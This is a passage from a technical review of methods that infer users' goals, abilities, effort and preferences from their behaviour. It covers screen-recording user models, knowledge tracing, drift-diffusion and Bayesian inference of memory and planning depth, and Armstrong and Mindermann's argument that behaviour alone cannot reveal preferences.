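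Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the insights led to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an assistant proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half drew on insights, and the rest only on facts about the task. One student was writing a report on AI and social media. Based on the insight that she seemed to switch between apps when work felt uncertain, the assistant proposed dividing the report into small steps with scheduled breaks. Without the insights, it proposed an outline. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the insight-based actions 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

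Some insights turned an observation into a criticism. One participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in problematic tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but didn't think it was a problem. Another participant had recorded her screen during spring break, so several insights described her holiday habits as if they were typical of her.

Tempo, a system by Sapkota and colleagues, infers a user's higher-level life goals, or strivings, and lets her correct them. Before recording starts, she answers 12 questions about her roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Language models then convert screenshots into operations, group these into actions and activities, and propose strivings that would explain the activities. The user can reword, merge or remove strivings, or move an activity from one to another. Tempo keeps these corrections when it processes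 new screenshots.

Corrections can greatly change the strivings Tempo infers. Tempo had classified the first author's messages about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper as part of an effort to build a professional reputation, when they were just administrative work. Removing that activity led Tempo to merge two strivings into a different one.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week without seeing its conclusions. At the end, they rated strivings from the full system and from two simplified versions without knowing which was which. Adding the user's answers to the 12 questions improved the ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Organising the evidence into levels improved the ratings of the whole set by 0.72 points, mainly because the set better reflected what mattered to participants rather than what they happened to do.

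The benefit of the 12 answers is hard to interpret because some of it may come from Tempo repeating participants' own answers back to them. The questions asked what mattered most to participants in their work, relationships, health and other areas. Participants later rated whether each striving captured something that mattered to them, and the version with the answers scored highest on this rating. One participant said that some strivings relied too heavily on those answers to interpret mundane actions.

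Participants also edited the strivings, once when they could see the activities behind each one and once when they could see only the screenshots. With the activities, 93% said they could understand why the system had produced each goal, compared with 43% with only the screenshots. The strivings in the two cases also came from different versions of Tempo, so their quality may account for some of the gap.

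### What a person's agreement shows

Most of this evidence is that people agreed with statements they read about themselves. They might have agreed because a statement was accurate, flattering, or general enough to fit almost anyone.

| System | Evidence | Share that users rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| General User Models | Emails | 76% |
| Without retrieval | Emails | 73% |
| Without retrieval or revision | Emails | 74% |
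| General User Models, in Gumbo | Screenshots | 79% |
| Tempo | Screenshots and 12 answers | 80% |
| Without the answers | Screenshots | 79% |
| Without the answers or levels | Screenshots | 79% |

The two research groups asked different questions, so the differences between their systems' results mean little. But within each study, removing major parts of the system hardly changed the share. Either those parts don't improve accuracy, or the question is too easy to show their effect.

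Tempo's users rated whether a statement described "something I actually do or try to do", which seems too easy to agree with. For example, one striving Tempo inferred was that a participant was developing games independently to establish a professional identity outside his studies. He could agree with that because he develops games, even if that isn't why he does it.

Some of the propositions inferred from emails are too general. Shaikh and colleagues list several propositions that participants judged accurate, including that one person values their privacy and that another knows investments can lose money. Most adults would agree with both. A third, that a person is annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu, is much more specific. Sapkota and colleagues warn of the Barnum effect, in which people believe that vague personality descriptions apply uniquely to them. One participant in the email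 study said that people should use General User Models instead of zodiac signs, and others compared the system to a BuzzFeed personality test.

Shaikh and colleagues recognise that a system can score well by stating the obvious, so they also asked participants to rank the versions. Ranking gives no advantage to statements that are merely true, but participants might still prefer the more flattering version.

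Flattery can't explain all the agreement, because people accepted some unwelcome statements. One Gumbo user confirmed being unhappy at work, and another confirmed struggling to fix bugs. But an unwelcome statement can still be general, and it can be gratifying to read. A participant who agreed that unread emails might be causing stress said, "I felt so validated by that".

People's agreement is weakest as evidence when a statement tells them something new about themselves, which is what these systems are most valued for. Someone who already knew that she wanted to manage the new branch can compare the statement with what she knew, but if the idea is new to her, she can only judge whether it sounds plausible, and reading it may change how she sees herself. Similarly, the volunteers in the Lumière study began trying features because the advice had mentioned them. Disagreement isn't decisive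 either, since people can be wrong about their own motives. One Tempo user could tell that a goal was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself".

Sapkota and colleagues respond by treating strivings as interpretations for the user to examine and showing the activities behind each one. They admit that several participants accepted strivings without checking this evidence because they found the system's output validating. The evidence may also be unrepresentative, since one participant worked harder than usual during the recording and another blocked WhatsApp.

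*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more independent check. It analyses Amazon browsing by 46 people who had separately completed questionnaires about their personality and shopping attitudes. These people never saw the system's conclusions, so they could not just agree with them.

For each action, a language model reconstructs what else the person could have chosen on the page, then proposes beliefs or preferences that would explain the choice. When one shopper picked a tasselled design from eight variants of a product, the model inferred a taste for "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". The system keeps up to 50 varied statements about each person and writes seven different personality profiles that could each explain them. It then averages the profiles' predictions, moving them towards published population averages where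 the evidence is weak.

Chen and colleagues compared the predictions with the questionnaire scores for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| One personality profile per person | 0.945 |
| Published population averages for everyone | 0.836 |
| Seven profiles per person, combined | 0.762 |
| This group's own averages for everyone | 0.662 |

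A single profile did worse than ignoring the browsing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping, such as assuming that every careful shopper is an anxious introvert. Combining seven profiles helped, though some of the improvement may come from moving the predictions towards the population averages. The best method gave all 46 people the same description. It requires the group's questionnaire scores, so it isn't a practical alternative, but it shows how well a description can fit people without distinguishing between them. The correlation between the combined predictions and the real scores averaged only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the study doesn't establish that the system could rank people on a trait.

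The system scored 76.6% at predicting answers about shopping attitudes on a five-point scale. A prediction one point away from the true answer scored 75%, so the overall score is not the percentage of answers it predicted correctly. The average error was 0.94 points.

The profiles were more useful for predicting behaviour. With one language model, adding an inferred profile raised the share of next actions predicted exactly from 19% to 26%, while adding a profile based on interviews and questionnaires lowered it to 17%. Chen and colleagues caution that the inferred profiles suit this task because they describe particular shopping decisions. In a separate test on later sessions from 27 people, the system's top three product categories included at least one correct category for everyone. Naming the most popular categories did so for 24 people. As with the copied sales figures in the previous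 section, a system can predict what someone will do next without identifying their reasons.

These questionnaires measured traits and attitudes, so they could not confirm a motive or a life goal. A stronger test of inferred motives and goals would also ask participants to rate statements that the system wrote about other people. If participants accepted 80% of their own statements and 70% of a stranger's, most of the agreement would come from statements general enough to fit many people. The strangers would need similar jobs and interests, or participants could spot the wrong statements from surface details. Participants could also write down their goals before seeing the system's list, and independent judges could compare the two.

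To test the explanation itself, researchers would need to choose between motives that fit the same behaviour, after recording in advance what they would expect the person to do under each one. If the person with the sales chart hopes to manage the new branch, she should lose interest in the report once the company appoints someone else, but if she fears that her own office will close, she should keep working on it.

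## Estimating what a user is able to do

Two people each take four seconds to find and click the chart command in an unfamiliar menu. One reads slowly. The other could have found the command in two seconds, but she is preparing her company's accounts and reads every label before clicking. A program that measures only time would score them equally. If it enlarged the menu text for both, only the slow reader would benefit.

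A capability is what a person can do under stated conditions, such as how fast she can find a command when she is rested and trying to be quick. Performance is what she did on one occasion, and it depends on her knowledge, practice and effort as well as her capability.

| Quantity | Meaning | The careful user at the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What she did on one occasion | Clicked the right command after four seconds |
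| Capability | What she could do under stated conditions | Could find it in two seconds |
| Knowledge | What she has learned | Knows what a chart is, but not where the command is |
| Familiarity | How much practice she has had with this interface | Has never opened this menu |
| Effort | The time and attention she chooses to spend | Reads every label |

Knowledge and familiarity usually grow together, but one can grow without the other. A colleague can tell a user in a moment where a command is, yet the user may need weeks of practice to find it without looking. Estimating emotional capacities, such as tolerance for frustration, requires other kinds of evidence (see "Estimating emotional states and traits").

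### Skill and caution in simple choices

Psychologists use drift-diffusion models to separate skill from caution in quick choices between two options. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, then chooses it. The drift rate *v* measures how fast she gathers useful evidence. The boundary separation *a* measures how much evidence she requires, so a careful person has a higher *a*. Another parameter covers the time she spends on everything else, such as moving the mouse. Kang and colleagues cite these models as related work in their study of spoken shopping routes, described in the first section.

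If she starts with no preference and the noise has a standard size of 1, the model gives:

share of correct choices = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × a))

average decision time = a / (2v) × tanh(v × a / 2)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Some invented values show what the formulas imply.

| User | Drift rate v | Boundary a | Correct | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and careful | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
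| Skilled and hurried | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 s |
| Less skilled | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.48 s |

The skilled, careful user takes as long as the less skilled one, so a program can distinguish them only by their errors. It therefore needs to record errors as well as times, and the task has to be hard enough that users make some. If both users nearly always click the right command, the program can't identify the careful one from their average times. Kang and colleagues also point out that these models usually describe single choices among a few options, whereas most computer tasks are long sequences of choices that depend on one another.

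### Tracing what a person knows

Knowledge tracing uses a person's right and wrong answers to estimate whether she has mastered a skill. Tutoring programs use it to decide when a student is ready for new material. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. This version assumes that a student has either learned a skill or not, according to *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of the field. The program can't observe which, because a student who has learned the skill may slip and answer wrongly, and one who hasn't may guess correctly.

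The model needs four probabilities: that the student had mastered the skill beforehand, that she slips, that she guesses correctly, and that she learns the skill at each opportunity to practise. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) gives the update after a correct answer, where M is the current probability of mastery:

P(mastered | correct) = M × (1 − slip) / [M × (1 − slip) + (1 − M) × guess]

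A wrong answer has the opposite explanations, so the corresponding formula is:

P(mastered | wrong) = M × slip / [M × slip + (1 − M) × (1 − guess)]

The program then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

new M = P(mastered | answer) + (1 − P(mastered | answer)) × learn

Suppose that M is 0.4, the slip probability is 0.1, the guess probability is 0.2 and the student answers correctly. The probability that the student has mastered the skill and does not slip is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability that the student has not mastered it but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Given the correct answer, the probability of mastery is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. With a learning probability of 0.1, the probability of mastery rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

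Two more correct answers would raise the estimate to 0.95 and then 0.99. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.08, then risen to 0.17 after the learning step. The estimate also predicts the next answer. At 0.775, the predicted probability of a correct answer is 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2 = 0.74.

An office program could treat each search for the chart command as a test question, and count the answer as correct if the user opens the Insert menu first. If there are seven menus, a user with no idea where to look would guess right about one time in seven. The standard model does not account for how long an answer takes, so a user who reads every label before opening the right menu gets the same credit as one who opens it at once.

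The standard model underestimates the knowledge of students who often make careless mistakes. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that the model's four probabilities are set for each skill and are the same for every student. Corbett and Anderson originally estimated them from all students' data together, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021). Suppose a student's estimated probability of mastery is 0.775 and she answers wrongly. With the shared slip probability of 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.30 before the learning step. If the model used her own slip probability of 0.3, the estimate would drop only to 0.56.

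The standard model also assumes that people never forget. *StanBKT* (2026) describes a version with a forgetting probability. If that probability were 0.05 in the example, the learning step would give 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.74, slightly less than before the step. However, rates of forgetting can be hard to estimate. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) recovered the exact parameters of a related model from practice designed for that purpose, but its estimates failed on ordinary observational data. Tutoring systems still use Bayesian knowledge tracing. The same paper notes that neural networks often predict students' answers more accurately, but have no parameter that a teacher could read as mastery or forgetting.

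A program that doesn't account for users learning can mistake a new skill for an error. Wu, Zhang and Jokinen, in *Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction*, imagine a warehouse worker, Harry, who uses a scanner to identify the contents of boxes. He understands its ultrasound readings but not its radio-frequency ones, so the scanner should warn him if he selects radio frequency. Once he learns to read those too, the warning is wrong, but a scanner with an outdated model of Harry will keep giving it.

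The researchers tested a method for detecting such changes with ten people. In each of 12 rounds, a participant spent points to scan a box, then decided whether it contained a particular kind of electronic waste. For the first five rounds, each participant had a table for interpreting the scanner that left out one of its four sensors. Everyone then received a complete table. The program inferred which table a participant was using from the sensors she chose and her decision about the box.

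The program's accuracy rose over the first five rounds, fell sharply when the tables changed, and recovered by the later rounds. It had carried its posterior forward, so it took several rounds of new behaviour to outweigh the old evidence. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, they had a correct answer to check against. But participants received the new knowledge all at once, whereas someone like Harry would acquire it gradually and make mistakes along the way.

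### Perception and memory from menu clicks

In the study introduced in the first section, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used menu click times to estimate how people see and remember. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 21 paid participants saw a label, then clicked the matching item in an eight-item menu as quickly as possible. In about a tenth of the trials, the menu did not contain the item. The experiment also recorded eye movements. The researchers fitted their model only to the click times, but they used the eye movements to improve the model, set one of its priors and check its predictions. They knew what each person was looking for, so they only had to infer abilities (see "Why behaviour alone does not separate intent from ability").

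Click time alone is weak evidence about a user's perception. A search of 1.2 seconds could consist of three looks lasting 0.4 seconds each or six lasting 0.2 seconds each. To distinguish between these, the method uses a simulated user to predict how many items a person will look at.

The simulated menu has two groups of four related items. At each step, the simulated user can look at any item, select the one it is looking at, or declare that the target is absent. Looking at an item reveals how close its meaning is to the target's. Every look carries a penalty equal to the time it takes, a correct answer earns a large reward, and a wrong one brings a large penalty. The simulated user learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a table of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After 20 million practice searches, it takes the action with the highest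 value in the table for its current situation. Longer looks change the penalties, which may change the best strategy, so the researchers had to train a new simulated user for every set of parameter values they tried.

#### Approximate Bayesian computation and BOLFI

Approximate Bayesian computation compares real click times with simulated ones. In its simplest form, the researcher draws many parameter values from the prior, simulates click times with each, and keeps those whose simulated times are close to the real ones. The kept values approximate the posterior.

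The researcher has to define "close". Kangasrääsiö and colleagues measured it by adding the squared difference between the average times to the absolute difference between the standard deviations of the times. Their prior for fixation duration, the time the eyes rest on one item, was a bell curve centred on 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100. They considered values between 200 and 400 likely, but would accept 100 or 500 if the data strongly supported them.

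Each simulation takes about six hours, so the researchers used BOLFI (Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free inference), a variant that needs fewer simulations. BOLFI fits a smooth curve to the mismatches found so far and uses it to predict the mismatch at untried values, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then usually tries the value with the lowest predicted mismatch minus uncertainty. Suppose the curve predicts a mismatch of 0.5 ± 0.1 at 300 milliseconds and 0.7 ± 0.4 at 450 milliseconds. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.4 and 0.3, so BOLFI tries 450 milliseconds, where the predicted mismatch is higher but the actual mismatch could be much lower. In one study, 100 simulations running in parallel on 40 processor cores took 20 hours.

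#### Results for the whole group

The researchers first estimated only the fixation duration. The designers of the simulated user had set it to 400 milliseconds, based on earlier research, which gave a predicted average search time of 1.49 seconds. Approximate Bayesian computation estimated it at 244 milliseconds, which lowered the predicted time to 0.93 seconds, close to the real average of 0.92 seconds. This match is unsurprising, because the method fitted the fixation duration to the real search times. The predicted fixation durations also moved closer to the eye-tracking data, which is better evidence for the estimate.

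This average hid a large error. When the menu did not contain the target, the simulated user took several times as long as real people. It looked at about six items before giving up, whereas people looked at two.

The researchers then changed the measure of mismatch to compare search times separately for the two kinds of trial, while still fitting one set of parameter values to both. They also added features to the simulated user one at a time: a delay for confirming and clicking an item, a chance of recalling the whole menu at first glance, and a chance of taking in the items directly above and below the one it was looking at.

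| Simulated user | Fixation duration | Selection delay | Recall probability | Chance of seeing neighbouring items | Time if target absent | Time if target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 ms | – | – | – | 1.50 s | 0.77 s |
| With selection delay | 170 ms | 320 ms | – | – | 1.30 s | 1.00 s |
| With recall added | 290 ms | 300 ms | 87% | – | 0.57 s | 0.98 s |
| With neighbouring items added | 280 ms | 290 ms | 69% | 93% | 0.64 s | 1.00 s |
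| Real people | | | | | 0.49 s | 0.97 s |

Recall made the largest difference. People had seen the same menus repeatedly, and someone who remembers a menu can tell at once that an item isn't in it. With recall added, the predicted number of looks at a menu without the target fell from about six to 1.8, close to the observed 1.9. The method was fitted only to search times, but the match isn't a fully independent check, because the researchers added recall after noticing that some people needed just one look to decide the target was missing.

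The estimates depend on what else the simulated user can do. The estimated recall probability fell from 87% to 69% when the simulated user could also see neighbouring items, because both abilities reduce the number of looks needed and it isn't clear from the click times which one did. A designer who wanted to know how well people remember a menu would therefore get a different answer from each version. The last two versions fit similarly well, so click times alone give little reason to prefer 69%.

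#### Results for individual users

For individual users, the researchers estimated only recall and the chance of seeing neighbouring items, and kept the group's values for the two durations. They chose five people, some with search times close to the average and some with times far from it. Recall ranged from 54% to 76%, and the chance of seeing neighbouring items from 87% to 96%. For most of the five, the individual model predicted at least three of four measures better than the group model. Two of the four were search times from the data used to fit the model, so some improvement was certain. The other two were counts of looks, which the researchers had not used to fit the model.

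The individual models worked worst for participant S8, who was furthest from the average. S8 looked at 3.1 items when the target was absent and 2.7 when it was present. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suggest that this person may have been unusually careful to check the menu before declaring the target absent. S8 also had the lowest estimated recall, 54%. The simulated user has no parameter for carefulness, so the method could account for extra looks only by lowering its estimates of the two abilities. If the researchers are right, S8 is a real example of the careful user described at the start of this section, and the method underestimated her memory.

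Each individual model took 22 hours on 60 processor cores, so a program could not have used this method to adapt a menu while someone was using it.

### Memory limits estimated during use

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) present a faster method in *More Than Irrational*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They model a user who makes the best possible choices based on a faulty memory. For example, a person may look for her phone in places that seem to make no sense. If she has forgotten where she last used it, each place may be sensible to try given what she remembers. The researchers call this a biased belief.

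They tested the idea in a T-shaped maze on a small grid. The simulated user starts in a corridor. An object in a room at the bottom, such as a ball, shows which arm at the top is correct, and the user has to remember the object on the way up. At every step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. A single sighting survives five steps with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if θ is 0.1, but only 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 if θ is 0.4.

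The researchers trained a separate simulated user for each of 11 values of θ, from 0 (perfect memory) to 1 (immediate forgetting), and each learned a strategy suited to its own memory. At 0, the simulated user glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it stayed to look at the object several times, and at 0.7 it sometimes turned back to check again. At 1, it skipped the room and guessed, because it would immediately forget anything it saw there.

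#### The nested particle filter

An observer inferring θ doesn't know what the user currently remembers, and θ determines how that memory changes. The number of possible memories also grows with every step. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a nested particle filter, which tracks a limited sample of possibilities. The outer particles are candidate values of θ. Each has its own inner particles, which are possible contents of the user's memory if that value is correct.

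Each time the user moves, the filter updates every possible memory, dropping some sightings at the rate set by that memory's θ. It then works out what the user would believe with each memory and how probable the observed move would be given that belief. Memories that make the move probable gain weight, and so do their values of θ. For example, if the user turns back towards the object, values around 0.7 gain weight and a value of 0 loses weight. The trained users supply the move probabilities in advance, so the filter can run during the task.

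In tests across all 11 values of θ, the average estimate was within about 0.01 of the true value after 100 steps. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter's early estimates also included 0.6 as a plausible value, because the two often lead to the same moves. Accuracy was lower at one extreme of the parameter for how randomly the user moves. The paper's main text and appendix define that parameter in opposite ways, so it isn't clear whether accuracy was lower for the most erratic users or the most consistent ones.

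#### Choosing between a reminder and direct advice

Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that sees the whole maze but not the user's memory or θ. At each step, it can do nothing, remind the user of an earlier sighting, or recommend a move. It receives a reward when the user reaches the correct arm, a small penalty for each reminder, and a larger penalty for each recommendation.

| Simulated user's θ | What the assistant learned to do |
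|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely step in |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Give many more reminders and recommendations, mostly late in a trip |
| 0.9 to 1 | Rely more on direct recommendations |

The researchers explain that a very forgetful user is unlikely to remember a reminder for long, but can act on a recommendation at once. At a θ of 0.9, the user would have only a one in ten chance of remembering the reminder for another step.

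All of these tests used simulated users rather than people. The simulated users forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, and only their rate of forgetting was unknown. They believed every reminder and followed a recommendation whenever they were uncertain enough. The researchers also gave the filter a complete model of the maze. Real people may forget in other ways or ignore advice, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic users.

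A careful person with an excellent memory would be a particularly difficult case, because she would go back to double-check the object, just as a forgetful simulated user does. Unless the model included a preference for double-checking, the filter would probably raise its estimate of θ, and the assistant would start reminding her of things she already knew.

### How far ahead people plan

Planning depth is the number of steps a person considers before acting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It heads for the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the route takes more searching, even if the route is just as short. A limit on how far the agent can search explains this change. The Boltzmann rule from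 the first section can't explain it, because that rule depends only on the value of each option and not on how hard that value is to work out.

The researchers call this limit an inference budget. To estimate it, they run a planning procedure, record which action it ranks highest after each step, and compare these actions with what the person did. If a chess program's top-ranked move changes at the fifth step and then stays the same, a player who chooses the new move probably planned for at least five steps. The method takes little computation because one run of 20 steps also gives the result for any smaller number of steps.

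They tested it on three tasks. The navigation task used five simulated agents with budgets from 1 to 20, looking for the best of five exits from a maze. The language task used records of nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out of three. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. Choosing that word requires thinking about how the listener will interpret it, and the budget is the number of steps of this reasoning. The chess task used about 75,000 moves from games between people.

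| Task | Correct predictions with inferred budgets | Correct predictions with the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The comparison model in the maze and colour tasks was a Boltzmann model with an inferred level of noise. In chess, it was a model that varied how much players rely on habitual moves. The method had a large advantage in the maze, but the agents' routes there were generated by the same planning procedure that the method assumes, so the result shows how well it works when people plan exactly that way. With real people, the method predicted actions about as well as the comparison models.

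The budgets were more informative than the predictions. In the colour game, the method inferred that the weakest pairs used words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the inferred budget increased with the player's rating, but also with the opponent's strength and the time allowed per move. Someone who plans further in a slow game hasn't become more capable, so the budget measures how much people plan in particular conditions, which depends partly on effort. All the human estimates describe groups of players or games, not individuals.

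In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob said that an assistant could use such a model to step in when someone is about to make a mistake. The assistant would need estimates for individuals, and it would have to distinguish a person who could not plan any deeper from one who thought the move didn't merit more planning.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth change from moment to moment. They trained several simulated decision-makers with the same goals. Each adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another model determines which decision-maker best matches a person in each situation. The researchers tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road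 and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes people plan indefinitely far ahead.

This model's depth measures correlated with self-reported anxiety and acting without thinking. Even so, a single session may not measure a lasting trait. Kim and colleagues note that parameters estimated from laboratory tasks often change between sessions and correlate only weakly with questionnaires. They hope more realistic tasks will do better, but would need to retest the same people to find out.

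Some tasks can't reveal how far ahead a person can plan. If every decision in a program is over after two steps, someone who can plan three steps will behave like someone who can plan two. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) look for tasks that distinguish such people. Their simulated planners choose a path through a branching tree and can pay to uncover the rewards along the way. The planners differ in how many steps they look ahead and how many uncovered rewards they can remember.

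The researchers calculated each tree's expected information gain, which is how much a planner's behaviour would reduce uncertainty about these two limits on average. No tree was best for every purpose, because one that would reveal the most information on average might not allow the most accurate estimates from limited data. A program that observes only ordinary work cannot choose the task, and that work may never test the ability the program is trying to estimate.

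### Effort as decisions unfold in words

Speech gives evidence of effort that a list of choices leaves out. In the shopping task that Kang and colleagues analysed, a language model converts each person's spoken directions into steps on a grid. Each of the method's four effort parameters compares a person with what is normal for the same amount of movement, so 20 seconds of speech counts as more effort if it describes two steps than if it describes ten.

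Someone can therefore choose well and still score high on effort. One participant with mild cognitive impairment took a largely typical route but spoke for unusually long over several parts of it, so an error count would have missed their difficulty. Another took some odd turns but spoke for unusually long in only a few places.

The method can also show where in the task a person made a surprising choice. Among the 10% of each person's actions to which the model assigned the lowest probability, 29% were wrong turns away from the next goal, compared with 5% of all actions. The model's design partly explains this difference, because it gives lower values to moves that lengthen the route. A more useful example is a participant with a major cognitive disorder who walked past the meat section without buying the meat she needed. The model assigned this step a low probability even though she had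 made no wrong turn.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the choice parameter and the four effort parameters could help identify people with cognitive impairment. Using held-out data from 68 people, they measured how well each method separated people with and without impairment, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The parameters alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the shopping task's usual clinical score, and the two together scored 0.71. Adding the parameters to a language model's representation of what people said raised its score from 0.70 to 0.76. These are modest improvements in a small group, and none of the scores is high enough to diagnose an individual.

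This study defines effort narrowly, as time, words, turns and pauses. A person may talk for longer because she finds the task hard, wants to be sure the assessor has understood, or enjoys the conversation. The method can show that she used more words than most people would for the same route, but not why.

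## Why behaviour alone does not separate intent from ability

An email program has two similar buttons, Reply and Reply all. When a message has gone to a group, one user presses Reply all 73% of the time. A designer might want to know how much the user cares about answering everyone and how reliably she presses the button she wants.

Under the Boltzmann rule from the first section, the odds of her choosing Reply all are exp(β × d), where d is its value to her minus the value of Reply. Odds of 73 to 27 give β × d = ln(73/27), which is about 1. The log therefore determines β × d, but not β or d separately. Suppose we measure d as the number of minutes of her own time she would give up to get one outcome instead of the other.

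| Explanation | β | d | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slightly prefers to answer everyone and acts reliably on small preferences | 5 | 0.2 minutes | Nothing |
| She strongly prefers to answer everyone but often hits the wrong button | 0.1 | 10 minutes | Larger buttons |
| She prefers to answer only the sender but has confused the two icons | −1 | −1 minute | A warning before the message goes to everyone |

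A negative β means that a person chooses the worse option more often than the better one. All three rows predict exactly 73%, so a thousand more emails would make the measured rate more precise but would not help us tell the rows apart.

Changing the program might help tell the two users apart. If larger buttons doubled the clumsy user's β to 0.2, she would choose Reply all 88% of the time, while the user with the confused icons would stay at 73%. But this comparison works only if larger buttons change how accurately she clicks and not what she wants. Her rate could also rise to 88% because a big Reply all button made her keener to write to everyone.

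### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends beyond two buttons and the Boltzmann rule. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward. The reward scores what the person wants. The planner is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, biases and mistakes. Together, the planner and reward produce a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. To infer her intent, an observer has to split the policy back into a planner and a reward.

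In this argument, the observer has a large advantage because he already knows the user's whole policy. He can predict her every action, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

Every possible reward fits the user's policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that policy anyway. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, a result showing that no method can succeed without assumptions. As a result, whatever a program does on the user's behalf, its regret (the reward lost by not acting in the best way) would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the user's behaviour.

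Many of the splits that fit are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate and describe three.

| Split | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every outcome scores 0 | She does what she does, whatever the reward |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does: each action she takes scores 1 and any other scores 0 | She picks the highest score |
| Anti-rational | To avoid doing what she does: each action she takes scores −1 and any other scores 0 | She picks the lowest score |

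Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that generates the user's policy has 10,000 characters. Applying the planner to the reward also generates the policy, so no split can be much shorter than that. The indifferent split consists of the policy and perhaps one extra line. A realistic split must also include how biased the user is in each situation, which might bring it to 12,000 characters. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

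This last step, the claim that realistic splits are longer, is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by points such as the disagreement between cultures, and between individuals, over what counts as rational. Length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true split is the shortest. But a related result doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic split and have the planner minimise wherever it used to maximise, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is only slightly longer. So even with a short, accurate theory of human bias, simplicity would hardly favour the user's real wants over their exact opposite.

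Watching a user in more environments can resolve ambiguity about what she wants if the observer assumes that she plans well in all of them. For example, someone who always walks to work through the park may like the park or just want the shortest route, and closing the park gate would help to show which. But if the observer doesn't also know how she plans, the reversed split predicts the same behaviour as the original whether the gate is open or closed.

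Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. People routinely judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree, but according to this argument, they can do so only because they share such assumptions.

An observer could also look inside the person's decision process. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds a better hand. An observer who could read the steps of her calculation, and knew what each step represented, could tell which explanation was true. A program can't read a user's calculation this way.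 In practice, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour would again require many normative assumptions.

The theorem doesn't limit how well a program can predict what people do. It doesn't matter for an email program that only pre-selects the button the user is likely to press, but it does for one that warns her, changes a default or answers for her.

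### Assuming a particular kind of planner

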